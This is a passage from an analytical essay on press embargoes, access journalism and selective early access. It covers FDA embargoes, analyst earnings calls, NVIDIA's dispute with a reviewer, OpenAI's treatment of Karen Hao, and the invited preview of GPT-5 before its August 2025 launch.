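The next briefing, on 23 April, covered a much more controversial subject, a proposed rule to extend the agency's authority to electronic cigarettes. Officials invited the same outlets and several more, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Boston Globe*, the *Los Angeles Times*, Bloomberg and Politico. Rob Stein of NPR told the officials that his editors were uncomfortable with the ban on seeking reactions and asked for some leeway. The officials refused, and he came anyway.

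Officials kept other reporters away, sometimes with misleading answers. When Clara Ritger of the *National Journal* asked when the rule would appear, a press officer wrote that the FDA "can't speculate on the timing", although the press office knew the date and was already arranging the briefing. One press officer asked why Fox News was missing from the invitation list. A colleague answered that invited reporters had to have covered tobacco regulation, and the first officer pointed out that Fox had. The next morning John Roberts, a senior Fox correspondent, wrote in and offered to respect any embargo. The colleague asked whether he had subscribed to the agency's press announcements. Roberts later said the agency had told him the reason for the exclusion was "past experiences with Fox".

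A couple of hours after the briefing, officials heard that one of the reporters who attended was trying to arrange an interview with a member of Congress. The interview would take place after the embargo lifted, and the reporter had presumably revealed nothing important. Officials still called it a breach and warned everyone that violators would not be invited to future briefings.

The first AP story, published the following day, quoted only the heads of the FDA and its tobacco centre. Its reporter added outside comments later, but readers still got little sense of the dispute. Tobacco companies generally disliked the extra regulation, while anti-smoking groups tended to think the rule was too weak and too late. The story also didn't mention that a federal court had blocked the agency's earlier attempt to regulate e-cigarettes. The ban on comment can't fully explain that omission, since any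 reporter could have looked up the court case. But an outside lawyer or lobbyist would very likely have brought it up unprompted.

NPR and some other outlets added more context after the embargo ended. Only the *New York Times* told its readers about the ban on outside comment, and an FDA official wrote to its reporter to complain.

The April briefing broke the agency's 2011 policy in two ways, by banning outside comment and by covering a regulation. Little changed until Seife published his investigation in 2016. That October, AHCJ wrote to protest that the agency had "reneged" on its agreement. Jason Young, the FDA's acting head of media affairs, replied on 19 January 2017, his last full day in the job, that staff must not use close-hold embargoes "under any circumstances". The agency trained its press officers in the rule, AHCJ reported, and replaced its own policy with that of its parent,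 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

HHS's *Guidelines on the Provision of Information to the News Media* (2017) allow reporters to consult outsiders who accept the embargo, and they exclude regulatory matters from embargoes. The 2022 version keeps both provisions.

Young said that the embargoes had happened occasionally, though not recently, and blamed confusion about the rules in a very large agency. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a written plan that detailed the ban, or with an instruction in the lawsuit documents that the terms were "to be communicated verbally". Some officials may have been unaware of the policy, but they clearly understood the terms they were asking reporters to accept.

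Outsiders can't easily tell whether the practice has stopped. According to the Department of Justice's *Seife v. FDA* (2021), a court let the agency withhold most of the disputed records about how it had planned its announcements, but required it to release a few written after the e-cigarette announcement. The journalist Erin Marie Miller requested more recent records in *FDA Close-Hold Embargoes (2019-2021)* (2021). The agency replied that it had 3,380 pages to review, but Miller's public request file contains no released documents. The page count alone is weak evidence that the practice continued, since a search for records about embargoes could turn up a lot of routine email.

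### How much outside comment changes a story

*Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) looked at whether stories that quote outside experts exaggerate less. It combined the 668 British news stories that Sumner and colleagues had studied with 185 Dutch ones from 2015, all based on university press releases about health research. Only 7.5% of the British stories and 7.0% of the Dutch ones had a quote from an outside expert that didn't come from the press release.

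As in the earlier work, the researchers used the original papers as the baseline, so they could check 658 stories for exaggerated claims about cause and effect.

| Stories | Number | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| With a new quote from an outside expert | 46 | 13.0% |
| Without one | 612 | 28.1% |
| With a new quote from anyone | 325 | 27.7% |
| Without any new quote | 333 | 26.4% |

The odds of exaggeration were 2.6 times as high in stories that quoted no outside expert. (The odds are the number of exaggerated stories divided by the number of others, which is 172/440 without an outside expert and 6/40 with one.) The estimate is very imprecise because so few stories quoted an outside expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 6.3.

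New quotes in general made no measurable difference, and many of them came from the researchers themselves. Close-hold embargoes usually let reporters interview the source as much as they like, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, longer interviews won't make up for the lack of outside comment.

An outside expert might help readers judge a finding. When a study linked eating chocolate to a lower risk of heart disease, the BBC quoted a dietician at the British Heart Foundation, who said that nobody could advise people to eat lots of chocolate based on it. She had no stake in the finding and knew what that kind of study could not show.

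Still, the result is only a correlation. Careful reporters may be more likely both to call an expert and to avoid exaggeration, in which case the call itself might do nothing. Having more time could also lead to both. But the study may miss some of the benefit of outside advice because, as Bossema and colleagues point out, a reporter may talk to an expert without quoting them, or drop a story after hearing the criticism. The researchers wanted a larger sample before drawing firm conclusions.

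Outside experts aren't always ideal judges, either. In an earlier study they cite, a quarter of the supposedly independent commentators on medical research lacked relevant expertise, and more than half of the comments involved an academic conflict of interest.

The figures also suggest that a ban on outside comment would make no difference to most health stories, because most reporters who are free to quote an outside expert don't. The ban does more damage when the reporters are conscientious, like Stein or the journalists who contacted the Science Media Centre. Institutions that invite only experienced specialists are therefore restricting the reporters most likely to have consulted an outside expert.

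### Would letting experts in cause leaks?

Institutions that impose these embargoes say they want an orderly release. In 2014 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, released a report to journalists under a close-hold embargo. Its managing director told Embargo Watch that the aim was "a more orderly process", and promised to drop the policy. One of the board's press officers was blunter in a private email, wishing that there *were* more stenographers. The officer wrote that agencies that do good work often struggle to get their story told amid journalistic scepticism and partisan bickering.

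I don't take this complaint seriously, because those who are wrong can impose such terms too. Séralini also believed in his results and dismissed most of his critics as lobbyists, and his agreement protected a bad study in the same way.

The fear of leaks is more reasonable. FDA officials were discussing suspected leaks on the day of the e-cigarette briefing, and the agency's decisions can move share prices. Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media* (2016) reports that the columnist Megan McArdle accepted this point but worried that officials would use the restrictions to protect themselves from unwelcome stories.

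The obvious alternative is to let outside experts see the material if they accept the same embargo. In 2016 the AHCJ told the FDA that every major medical journal allows this, and that the agency's own policy did too. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak. If the news could move markets, briefing more than a dozen newsrooms is already risky, and McArdle's preferred solution, telling everyone at once, is safer. If a scientific paper or an advertising campaign leaks, the institution mostly loses some control over timing. An institution that is still worried about leaks could let a third party find the experts. The Science Media Centre already does this for journals, which often tell it about new papers early and trust it to respect the embargo.

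Fear of leaks also can't explain why the FDA objected to an interview planned for after the embargo. In court, its officials said embargoes give reporters time to understand technical subjects and ask the agency questions. That is a good reason to give reporters early access, but it doesn't justify forbidding them to ask anyone else.

Reporters could refuse these terms, or accept them and wait to publish until they had spoken to an outside source. Oransky asks why they feel they must publish the moment an embargo lifts if they don't have the whole story. But a newsroom that waits alone loses early readers to its competitors. Margaret Sullivan, then the public editor of the *New York Times*, wanted her paper to push back every time and be ready to walk away. A newspaper that important might get better terms by doing so, while a small website would probably just lose its early access.

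### Planet Nine and the choice of reporters

In January 2016 the California Institute of Technology gave a dozen reporters early access to a study suggesting that an undiscovered giant planet orbits far out in the solar system. Pallab Ghosh of the BBC protested in an open letter that other reporters working to a deadline had no chance to speak to the researchers, find independent views or digest the paper properly.

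This was favouritism, but Scientific American, which had a reporter among the twelve, does not say that Caltech stopped them from consulting other astronomers. The twelve reporters' readers could get a properly checked story on the first day, while Ghosh's had to wait or make do with a rushed one. Kiernan, the critic of journal embargoes, suspects that Caltech picked elite reporters so that their stories would influence everyone else's, but Caltech declined to discuss its reasons.

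Inviting more reporters would have answered Ghosh's complaint, but it would have done much less for the BICEP2 story, because even a hundred reporters with the same list of theorists would have had no experimentalist to call. If the FDA had let its guests seek outside comment, the first AP story might have been better, but Fox would still have been shut out. Similarly, an AI company that briefs only a few friendly reporters creates a selection effect even if they can consult anyone. Inviting every reporter would avoid that, but the company could still keep independent experts out of all the first stories.

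## Access journalism and the threat of losing access

Access journalism is reporting that depends on a source's continued cooperation, which gives the writer a reason to soften criticism of the source. A critical writer risks losing access, while readers get most of the benefit of the criticism. Suppose a reviewer finds a fault in a new AI model, and reporting it would save 10,000 readers a $20 subscription each, or $200,000 in total. The reviewer would gain some attention, but might not get the next model early if the company took offence. Readers can punish a soft review by leaving, but only if they discover the fault and realize that the reviewer knew about it.

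Researchers have studied this problem most closely in company reporting, so most of the evidence applies to AI only by analogy.

### Three effects that look alike

Coverage by people with early access may be favourable for several reasons. A writer who wants another invitation may leave out a complaint. The company may stop inviting writers who complain. A writer may also come to like the company after weeks of talking to its engineers and using its products.

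Readers can't tell from the coverage alone whether reviewers softened their criticism, the company excluded critics, or reviewers sincerely liked the product, but the remedies differ. A company could reduce softening by promising reviewers early access to its next model whatever they wrote, if they believed the promise. To stop the company from excluding critics, someone else would have to choose the reviewers. Neither step would do much about sincere liking, but that isn't always a bias, since someone who has used a product for a month may have found merits that a newcomer would miss.

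Exclusion is the easiest of these effects to study, because researchers can check whether writers lose access after criticizing a company. To detect softened criticism, researchers would need to know what the writer privately thought. Sincere liking is hard to study because the coverage looks the same whether the company invited people who already admired it or they came to admire it after being invited, and either may happen.

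### What critical analysts lose

Securities analysts forecast companies' earnings and rate their shares for investors, often on a scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". Like AI reviewers with early access, they are supposed to judge a company whose help they need. Managers can punish an analyst by refusing to return calls, cancelling meetings or ignoring questions, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

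Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for signs of such punishment in roughly 20,000 ratings from September 1993 to June 2002. They couldn't listen to private conversations between managers and analysts, so they measured how accurately each analyst forecast earnings before and after issuing a rating. Friendly analysts' forecasts improved more than other people's, which is consistent with managers telling them more. Analysts who downgraded a company gained significantly less accuracy than those who upgraded it.

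This evidence is indirect, because an analyst who is enthusiastic about a company may simply study it harder. But the timing supports the suspicion about managers. The pattern disappeared after October 2000, when the United States restricted what companies could tell analysts privately, and there is no obvious reason why enthusiastic analysts would have started studying companies less at that time.

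Matsumoto pointed out that analysts are less inclined to write a negative report if they expect to lose information afterward. This threat can work without being carried out, because a company never has to exclude anyone if every analyst is too worried to criticize it. A company with no record of excluding critics may therefore be tolerant, or it may be so intimidating that no analyst criticizes it.

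### The rule against selective disclosure

The American restriction is called Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD. Before it, managers could give analysts at large investment banks information that might move the share price without telling smaller investors. Cohen, Lou and Malloy explain in *Playing Favorites* (2013) that since 23 October 2000, a company that intentionally reveals material information has had to reveal it to all investors and analysts at the same time. If it reveals such information by accident, it has 24 hours to tell everyone else.

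Chen and Matsumoto found no statistically significant favouritism under the new rule. They had seven years of data from before the rule and less than two years from after it, so they could more easily have missed an effect in the later period. But Cohen and colleagues cite five other studies that concluded the rule had curbed selective disclosure.

In one survey, 80% of analysts said that companies had become less forthcoming with earnings guidance, meaning hints about coming profits. By 65% to 12%, they also said that the quality of the information they received had dropped. But these analysts were losing an advantage over ordinary investors, so their complaints don't show that investors as a whole knew less.

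It is less clear whether the rule made analysts franker. In *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD*, Chen and Palmon found that ratings came to react more evenly to good and bad news. But they compared periods before and after both the rule and a 2003 settlement between regulators and large investment banks over biased research. The two reforms came too close together for this comparison to show how much each contributed.

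Companies can still meet analysts and investors privately if they reveal nothing material, and these meetings remain valuable. Brokerages often host conferences where company managers meet investors. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (2012) found that share prices moved more on rating changes by analysts whose firms hosted such conferences for the company. These analysts also made more accurate forecasts. The host firms may simply employ better analysts, but skill alone can't easily explain why the effect on prices was strongest in the days after a conference.

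Large investors also get private access to companies. Brown, Call and colleagues (2018) surveyed investor relations officers and found that companies rarely let investment institutions ask questions on public earnings calls, but offer private calls afterwards and give priority to institutions that hold many shares.

### Choosing who asks the questions

A company can choose whose questions to answer even on a public call. American companies usually hold an earnings call every quarter, at which managers discuss results and take questions. Cohen and colleagues asked InterCall, which ran more than 85% of the calls for America's 100 largest companies, how the calls worked. Many companies used a system that showed executives each listener's name and employer, and whether they wanted to ask a question. The executives then told the operator over a private line whom to call on next. On a typical American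 call, fewer than four of the roughly ten analysts covering the company got to speak.

Analysts care about asking questions, even though everyone hears the answers, because the analyst who asks can request the one detail that completes an analysis others don't have. Cohen and colleagues found that analysts' forecasts became more accurate after they had asked a question.

*Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls* (Mayew, 2008) studied American calls from 2002 to 2005, when Regulation FD was already in force. Analysts who rated a company more favourably were more likely to ask a question on its call. Downgrading a company reduced an analyst's chances of asking questions later, but only for analysts who were not prestigious. If AI companies behave similarly, famous commentators can criticize them with less risk of losing access than obscure ones.

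Cohen and colleagues confirmed the main pattern with American calls from 2003 to 2015. An analyst covering a company had a 38% chance of getting to speak, and each step up the five-point rating scale added about six percentage points. If every step matters equally, an analyst who said "buy" was about 12 points more likely to speak than one who said "sell". The result held among analysts covering the same company in the same quarter, so differences in how many questions companies take don't fully explain it. It also held when they compared how different companies treated the same analyst, so optimists' being more talkative doesn't fully explain it either. They found the same preference for optimists in Britain, Canada, France and Japan.

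Analysts who got to speak rated companies 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.61 for those who didn't. Companies favoured analysts who rated them more highly, but they didn't exclude critics altogether.

Cohen and colleagues also could not prove that companies had refused anyone. Neither InterCall nor the companies would reveal who had asked to speak, and critical analysts may have just preferred to keep quiet. But one analyst, Colin Gillis, who was sceptical about Amazon, told the *Seattle Times* in 2013 that the company was not letting him ask questions on its calls.

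Without the lists, the researchers looked at what happened after calls dominated by friendly analysts. The packaging company Sealed Air held such a call in April 2007. Eleven analysts covered the company, but only a few who rated it highly spoke, and some of them joked with the chief executive. Three months later, Sealed Air missed its earnings forecasts and its shares fell 7%.

Companies that favoured friendly analysts later reported worse earnings surprises and had to correct their accounts more often. An investor who bet against these companies and on the others around the next call would have earned up to 1.49% a month more than standard risk factors explain. In 25–30% of calls, the operator or a manager said at the end that there were no more questions, which suggests that nobody had been refused. After those calls, having friendly questioners did not predict significantly worse returns.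 The best explanation is that some companies chose their questioners to hide bad news.

Companies also favoured friendly analysts more when they may have had more to hide. The gap in ratings between the analysts who spoke and those who didn't was 20% larger at companies that had met their earnings forecasts exactly or beaten them by a single cent, which can be a sign of creative accounting. The favouritism most often lasted a single quarter, but long runs were more common than they would have been if companies had picked questioners at random.

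An unusually friendly group of early reviewers might therefore be a warning about an AI model, although nobody has tested this. AI companies can choose who tries the product as well as who asks about it, which gives them one advantage over Sealed Air in hiding bad news. But they can hide it only briefly, because paying customers can start finding a model's faults on launch day, whereas Sealed Air's investors had to wait three months for the next earnings call.

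Losing access can damage an analyst's career. *Do Analysts and their Employers Value Access to Management?* (2016) studied analysts who lost their jobs when their brokerages closed. Those whom companies had often invited to ask the first questions did better in the job market than colleagues from the same brokerage. Access was only part of the reason, because it partly reflected skill that the usual measures had missed.

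Analysts can also please managers by issuing earnings forecasts that are easy to beat. Mayew, Sethuraman and Venkatachalam (2020), in *Individual analysts’ stock recommendations, earnings forecasts, and the informativeness of conference call*, note that earlier research linked access to these "beatable" forecasts as well as to favourable ratings. A low forecast sounds like criticism, but it lets the company announce that it did better than expected. A measure of softening that only counts compliments would miss this.

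### Reporters' own accounts

Financial journalists depend on companies in similar ways. For *Meet the Press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 of them in April and May 2018 and interviewed some of them afterwards. The journalists said that holding companies to account was one of their profession's most important aims, but that they often faced negative consequences when they portrayed a company unfavourably.

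In the same survey, 63% said they used private contacts with a company's management (LeCompte, *How Financial Journalists Work*). Their employers encourage this. Roush reports that business journalists have stronger incentives to find original information than to pass on what a company has told everyone, and that they prefer exclusive stories from sources inside companies (*Biz journalists want to write exclusive stories, not just disseminate*, 2018). A journalist who loses those sources therefore does worse at the part of the job that employers value.

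The journalists thought accuracy was the most important criterion by which their employers judged them, at 94%. An emphasis on accuracy offers limited protection against softened coverage, since a reporter can soften a story by leaving something out while keeping it accurate.

The survey gives good evidence that reporters believe criticism leads to retaliation, but it can't show how often they hold back to avoid it. Reporters who have softened a story may not want to admit it to a researcher. They may also mistake a busy press office for retaliation when their calls go unanswered.

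### NVIDIA and the wrong kind of review

In December 2020 NVIDIA tried to use access to its graphics cards to change what a reviewer covered, rather than what it concluded. The company told Hardware Unboxed, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, that it would no longer send the channel its own-brand "Founders Edition" cards. The channel's reviews focused on rasterization, the usual way of drawing three-dimensional games, while NVIDIA wanted more attention for ray tracing, which simulates how light behaves and was a selling point of its new cards. Bryan Del Rizzo, who handled public relations for NVIDIA, wrote that the company would reconsider "should your editorial direction change".

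NVIDIA had a case for denying Hardware Unboxed free graphics cards, since no company owes them to reviewers. Both of the new games consoles supported ray tracing, and a channel that ignored the technique would have left out something buyers might care about. Del Rizzo said the company was sending its cards to outlets that recognized how gaming was changing. Hardware Unboxed could still get cards with NVIDIA chips from other manufacturers, and NVIDIA would still supply software and press materials before release.

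In *The ugly side of Nvidia*, Lal and Franco defended Hardware Unboxed. They were hardly neutral, since they write for TechSpot, which publishes written versions of the channel's reviews. But they argued convincingly that reviewers should focus on what buyers will use, and said that 99% of games on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, relied on rasterization alone. They also pointed out that NVIDIA's own website quoted the channel's praise for DLSS, another of the company's new graphics technologies. Hardware Unboxed had criticized an early version of DLSS and praised a later one, as an honest reviewer would if the product had improved.

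The channel published the news, other reviewers protested, and NVIDIA apologized and reversed its decision in less than 48 hours. Lal and Franco gave much of the credit to two popular channels, Linus Tech Tips and Gamers Nexus. A reviewer without such support might have had to either buy the cards or change their reviews.

Gamers Nexus also noted that, after the email, viewers might suspect that anyone who covered ray tracing had given in to NVIDIA. A threat like this can damage the credibility of reviewers who sincerely like the product, which makes their praise less useful to the company.

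The case is unusually clear because NVIDIA put its reasons in writing. Lal and Franco say that other outlets had similar experiences, but that companies generally ignored them without explaining why. An outlet that is ignored can't easily tell whether it is being punished or whether samples are short. An AI commentator who doesn't get early access to the next model would have the same difficulty, especially when most people don't get it either.

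### OpenAI and Karen Hao

The best-documented AI case concerns interviews rather than early use of a model. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days inside OpenAI for a profile that *MIT Technology Review* published in 2020. OpenAI was then a non-profit that promised openness, but Hao found that it tightly controlled what she could see and whom she could interview. She argued that the company's public image didn't match what it was doing.

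Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that OpenAI blacklisted her from interviewing anyone there again, although she thought she had been "quite nice to them". She later learned that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to staff about her article. By her account, he said it was bad and would affect fundraising, but that they should prove her wrong with good work rather than give her more attention by fighting her publicly.

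When Hao began her book *Empire of AI*, OpenAI said it would cooperate, even though she had warned it that she would take a critical view. They discussed the details for almost six months before OpenAI changed its mind, Hao told Mashable in an interview republished in Creative Collaboration's *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025).

Hao thinks the talks ended because her direct emails to employees frustrated OpenAI and because the company could choose to help other authors instead. So her criticism may have mattered less to the second refusal than to the first. She had held back from approaching employees while she negotiated, and she wondered whether OpenAI had offered cooperation partly to limit how many people she contacted. There is no way to know whether OpenAI intended this, but the hope of access delayed her reporting, and she never got access.

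Hao told Big Think that OpenAI made no formal response to the book. But Altman posted about it indirectly shortly before publication, writing that OpenAI had participated in only two of the books about the company, that no book would get everything right, and that some people were "so intent on twisting things". If he sincerely believed that about Hao, he had an ordinary reason to refuse her, since people generally don't give interviews to someone they expect to misrepresent them.

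One of the two books he recommended, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, came out on the same day as Hao's and is a useful comparison. Hagey had access to Altman, his family and his friends, but she was still critical. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* called her book "no hagiography", and it reported accusations that Altman had lied to members of his own board. Hao's book corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's and often adds detail, according to Transformer's *Book Review*. Even if Hagey softened her account, she evidently included much that Altman would have preferred she leave out.

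Hao now thinks losing access helped her, because it made her report more aggressively. She interviewed more than 250 people for the book. She also thinks access journalism is still very common in technology, since struggling publications rely on scoops to attract readers. When OpenAI first cut her off, her mentors told her that another door would always open. That is good advice for a reporter who needs interviews, because former employees and other insiders may talk when the company won't, but it is less helpful to a reviewer who wants to test an unreleased model, because the company usually controls every copy.

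## The invited preview of GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after letting some outsiders use it for two weeks or more. Several of them published detailed reviews and described how they got access. A loud public reaction followed within hours, so the launch offers a rare chance to compare early testers' views with everyone else's. The evidence is specific to AI, but it covers only one launch and consists mostly of blog and social media posts.

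### The filmed preview

About two weeks before the launch, OpenAI invited five software developers to its headquarters for a "preview event". Willison (2025) was one of them and named the others as Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang, who writes as swyx. To attend, Willison had to sign an NDA and a video release. He suspected the event might be about GPT-5. OpenAI gave all five early access to the new models and paid them for a couple of hours of their time, during which a professional crew filmed them trying the models. The film was on YouTube on launch day.

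The five therefore helped OpenAI promote GPT-5 in the film and also reviewed it on their own sites and channels. Willison mentions no condition on what he could write once the model was out, and he kept using it long after filming.

Other people had early access without appearing in the film. OpenAI let Matt Shumer, the entrepreneur who later reviewed GPT-6 Astra, use GPT-5 from 21 July. The economist Tyler Cowen and Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, also had early access. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Mollick said that he takes no money from AI companies, has no agreements with them except NDAs, and never shows them his posts in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed reporters, according to Fortune (2025).

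### What the early testers wrote

The early testers liked GPT-5, though some liked it much more than others. After two weeks of daily use, Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, called the model his new favourite but "not a dramatic departure from what we've had before". When he asked it to sort a table of prices, it put two models in the wrong order. He also looked critically at OpenAI's safety results for prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will obey them. OpenAI's chart showed GPT-5 resisting these attacks better than other models, but attackers given up to ten tries still succeeded 56.8% of the time. Willison warned developers not to assume that the problem had gone away.

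Cowen's review was shorter and warmer. In Marginal Revolution's *GPT-5, a short and enthusiastic review* (2025), he disclosed his early access and called GPT-5 the best learning tool he had. But he said he was judging it on his own topics of interest, which that day included an Irish coinage dispute of 1724 and the history of Buddhism.

Shumer was disappointed for about the first week. GPT-5 seemed to him like "GPT-4.2 at best", only slightly better than the model he had been using. Then one night he gave it the specification for a complicated product that he and his lead engineer had expected to take weeks or months to prototype. He had a working prototype an hour later, and ended up calling GPT-5 "a true leap". He still preferred an older OpenAI model, o3, for searching the web, because GPT-5 stopped looking too soon, and another, GPT-4.5, for emotionally delicate emails. He also found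 that GPT-5 sometimes ignored instructions unless he repeated them at the top of his request.

Hylak made the boldest claim, writing in Latent Space's *GPT-5 Hands-On* that GPT-5 was the closest anyone had come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His main evidence was programming, where GPT-5 had resolved a set of software package conflicts that o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had failed to fix. But he thought it wrote worse than GPT-4.5 and perhaps even GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. He also guessed that most non-developers wouldn't see the appeal for a few months. His company had started giving customers a GPT-5 product that morning, so he had a business reason to hope the model was as good as he said.

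In *An exclusive inside look at GPT-5*, Vo compared the model with the older GPT-4.1 on the kinds of documents that product managers write. She found that GPT-5 was excellent at technical detail but tended to skip business questions. Mollick called GPT-5 "a big deal" and said it had built him a working 3D city editor from a vague request. But he warned that it was somewhat arbitrary in deciding which questions were hard. When he asked for a drawing of an otter using a laptop on a plane, GPT-5 treated the request as easy about two thirds of the time, and those drawings were much worse.

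Anyone who read all these reviews would have known before trying GPT-5 that it wasn't a great writer, could be careless with instructions, and might choose a weak model for a hard question. These were all common complaints over the next few days. People who watched only the film, or remembered only the most quotable lines, would have been less prepared for these problems.

### The first days after release

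The most serious technical problem was with the router. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a group of models, and the router software chose which one answered each question. It was meant to send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned before answering. In the press briefing, Altman had presented the router as a fix for ChatGPT's old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess".

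GPT-5's router broke on launch day. OpenAI said in an update, which Willison (2025) quoted the next day, that the router had been down "for a chunk of the day", making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Mollick wrote on 9 August, after the fix, that someone who asked "GPT-5" a question still sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within the same conversation (quoted in Willison, 2025). He pointed to the benchmark company Artificial Analysis, which ranked GPT-5 first at its highest reasoning setting but below GPT-4.1 at its lowest.

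The angriest users were upset that OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning, so people who preferred GPT-4o could no longer choose it. One complaint on Reddit got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. The user who posted it said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human.

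OpenAI gave way the day after launch, saying that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, though free users did not get it back. By Sunday, 10 August, Altman had also promised that paying users could send about 3,000 requests a week to the reasoning model, and that ChatGPT would show which model had answered.

Some programmers were unhappy too. hitradostava (2025), in *GPT5 is worse than 4.1-mini for text and worse than Sonnet 4*, found GPT-5 slow and unreliable, and attributed the favourable reviews to OpenAI's "PR machine". The post exaggerated Willison's praise by saying he had called GPT-5 the best. But it shows that early praise can damage a reviewer's credibility even when the review is full of caveats.

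The overall reception was mixed rather than hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, collected dozens of reactions and arranged them roughly from positive to negative. When an OpenAI employee asked people on Twitter about the new model, opinions of it ranged from horrible to excellent, and Mowshowitz judged the typical view to be that it was good but not great. He agreed, and said that OpenAI had botched the launch. In a later post, he argued that AI was still progressing rapidly, including at OpenAI. After a week of testing, the reviewer for Understanding AI found GPT-5 the most capable model they had ever used, but not the dramatic breakthrough that people expected from the name.

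Neither the early testers nor the people who complained were representative of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI chose the early testers, and someone who has just lost a favourite chatbot is much more likely to post about it than someone who hasn't noticed a change. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and most of them posted nothing about GPT-5.

### Browne's second verdict

Browne, who makes videos about programming and AI, loved GPT-5 when he tested it before its release. After many viewers hated the released model and accused him of being a paid promoter, he made another video. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson* reports his explanation that the released model was not the same as the one he had tested.

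He could have meant that OpenAI had changed the model itself, or that people were getting a different mix of models and settings from the one he had used. Either would make his review a poor guide to the product. The broken router and the mix of models are well documented, but there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI made the underlying model worse between the preview and the launch.

Hylak also became more critical after the release. He said that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was not the same as GPT-5 in the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. He still thought GPT-5 was "a fantastic model" with the right software around it, but he said ChatGPT was "really bad right now" and that he had no idea how OpenAI had let that happen.

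This is the reverse of the GPT-6.2 dispute, in which OpenAI suggested that harsh reviewers had tested a worse version than the one it released.

### Why the early reviews were warmer

At least four things could explain why the early testers were more positive than the public. OpenAI may have chosen people who were likely to be enthusiastic. They may have felt kindly towards the company because it had invited them. They may have had too little time to find GPT-5's faults, or they may have been using a better product than the public got.

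Some evidence suggests that OpenAI chose enthusiasts. Mowshowitz noted that Cowen had been a big booster of OpenAI's o1 and o3, so OpenAI could reasonably have expected a kind review of its next model from him. *GPT-5 Is Here* says that its writer got no embargoed access and believed this was because he was sometimes hard on OpenAI. He may be right, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whom it considered and rejected.

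There is much better evidence that the testers were unusual in how they used AI. All five guests in the film were developers, and programming was one of GPT-5's main strengths. The loudest complaints came from people who missed GPT-4o's personality. Five honest developers, chosen without regard to whether they liked OpenAI, could easily have failed to foresee how much those people would mind the change. OpenAI seems not to have foreseen it either, since Altman later admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. So the choice of testers may have misled the company as well as its customers.

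Birchtree favours the explanation that being a guest affected Browne. It considers him sincere, but argues that people who like a product will like it even more if they get to be part of the launch. The writer says this applies to him too, as he was far more excited recording a podcast in a special room at a conference than he would have been on an ordinary call. The explanation is plausible, but Browne denied that the visit had influenced him, and nobody can know what he would have thought of GPT-5 at home.

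A comparison with the other testers gives this explanation only modest support. Cowen, Mollick and Shumer did not appear in the film, yet they praised GPT-5 about as warmly as the guests did. Willison was a guest, and his review was one of the more measured. If the visit had been the main cause, the guests should have praised GPT-5 more than the others. Goodwill also did not stop Hylak from attacking ChatGPT within days of the launch. The comparison can't show how much early access influenced the reviews, because everyone in it had received that favour from OpenAI.

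Lack of time explains less than it might seem to. The filmed session lasted only a couple of hours, but Willison had the model for two weeks and Shumer for 17 days. Shumer also became more positive with time. His first impression was that GPT-5 felt like GPT-4.2. On launch day an outsider, the computer scientist Licato, said in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI should have called it GPT-4.2. With only a week, Shumer would have written a review that was closer to the public reaction but wrong by his own later judgment.

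More time also doesn't help if a tester keeps using a model in the same way. Willison reported that he hadn't seen GPT-5 hallucinate (confidently state a false fact) in two weeks of use. After readers objected, he added that he was probably avoiding the problem unconsciously, because he knew from experience not to ask for things like citations when a model couldn't search the web. A beginner might have seen GPT-5 hallucinate much sooner.

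The best-supported explanation is that the public got a different product from the one early testers used, counting everything a customer gets and not only the model. The router failed on launch day, after the testers had formed their opinions. The usage limits were also new to the public, and many people thought they would be permanent. Shumer recommended the automatic setting to most users but mostly chose the reasoning model himself. Anyone who followed his advice relied on the router, and on launch day would often have got answers from a weaker model than the one he praised.

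Early testers could also use GPT-5 for what it did well and go back to older models for the rest, as Shumer did with o3 and GPT-4.5. By the time his readers could try GPT-5, many of them had lost those alternatives, so they were judging it as a replacement rather than an addition. Willison had the system card and noted that OpenAI clearly meant GPT-5 to replace most of its other models, but he described GPT-4o's immediate removal as a surprise.

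Even this explanation has limits. Mollick found the router unreliable before the launch, so that fault was not entirely new. Some early praise also held up well on the released product. In September, Willison, in his series *GPT-5*, called the public version of the reasoning model "shockingly good at search", whereas Shumer had ranked it below o3 for search in the preview. OpenAI may have improved the model, or the two men may have been searching for different things.

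One launch can't show how much each explanation contributed, because they all applied to the same few people at once. Browne was a developer, a guest and a user of the preview version, so three of the explanations account for his enthusiasm equally well. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would have had to pick some testers at random, invite only half of them to its offices, and ask everyone to test the released product again.

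### How much selection could matter

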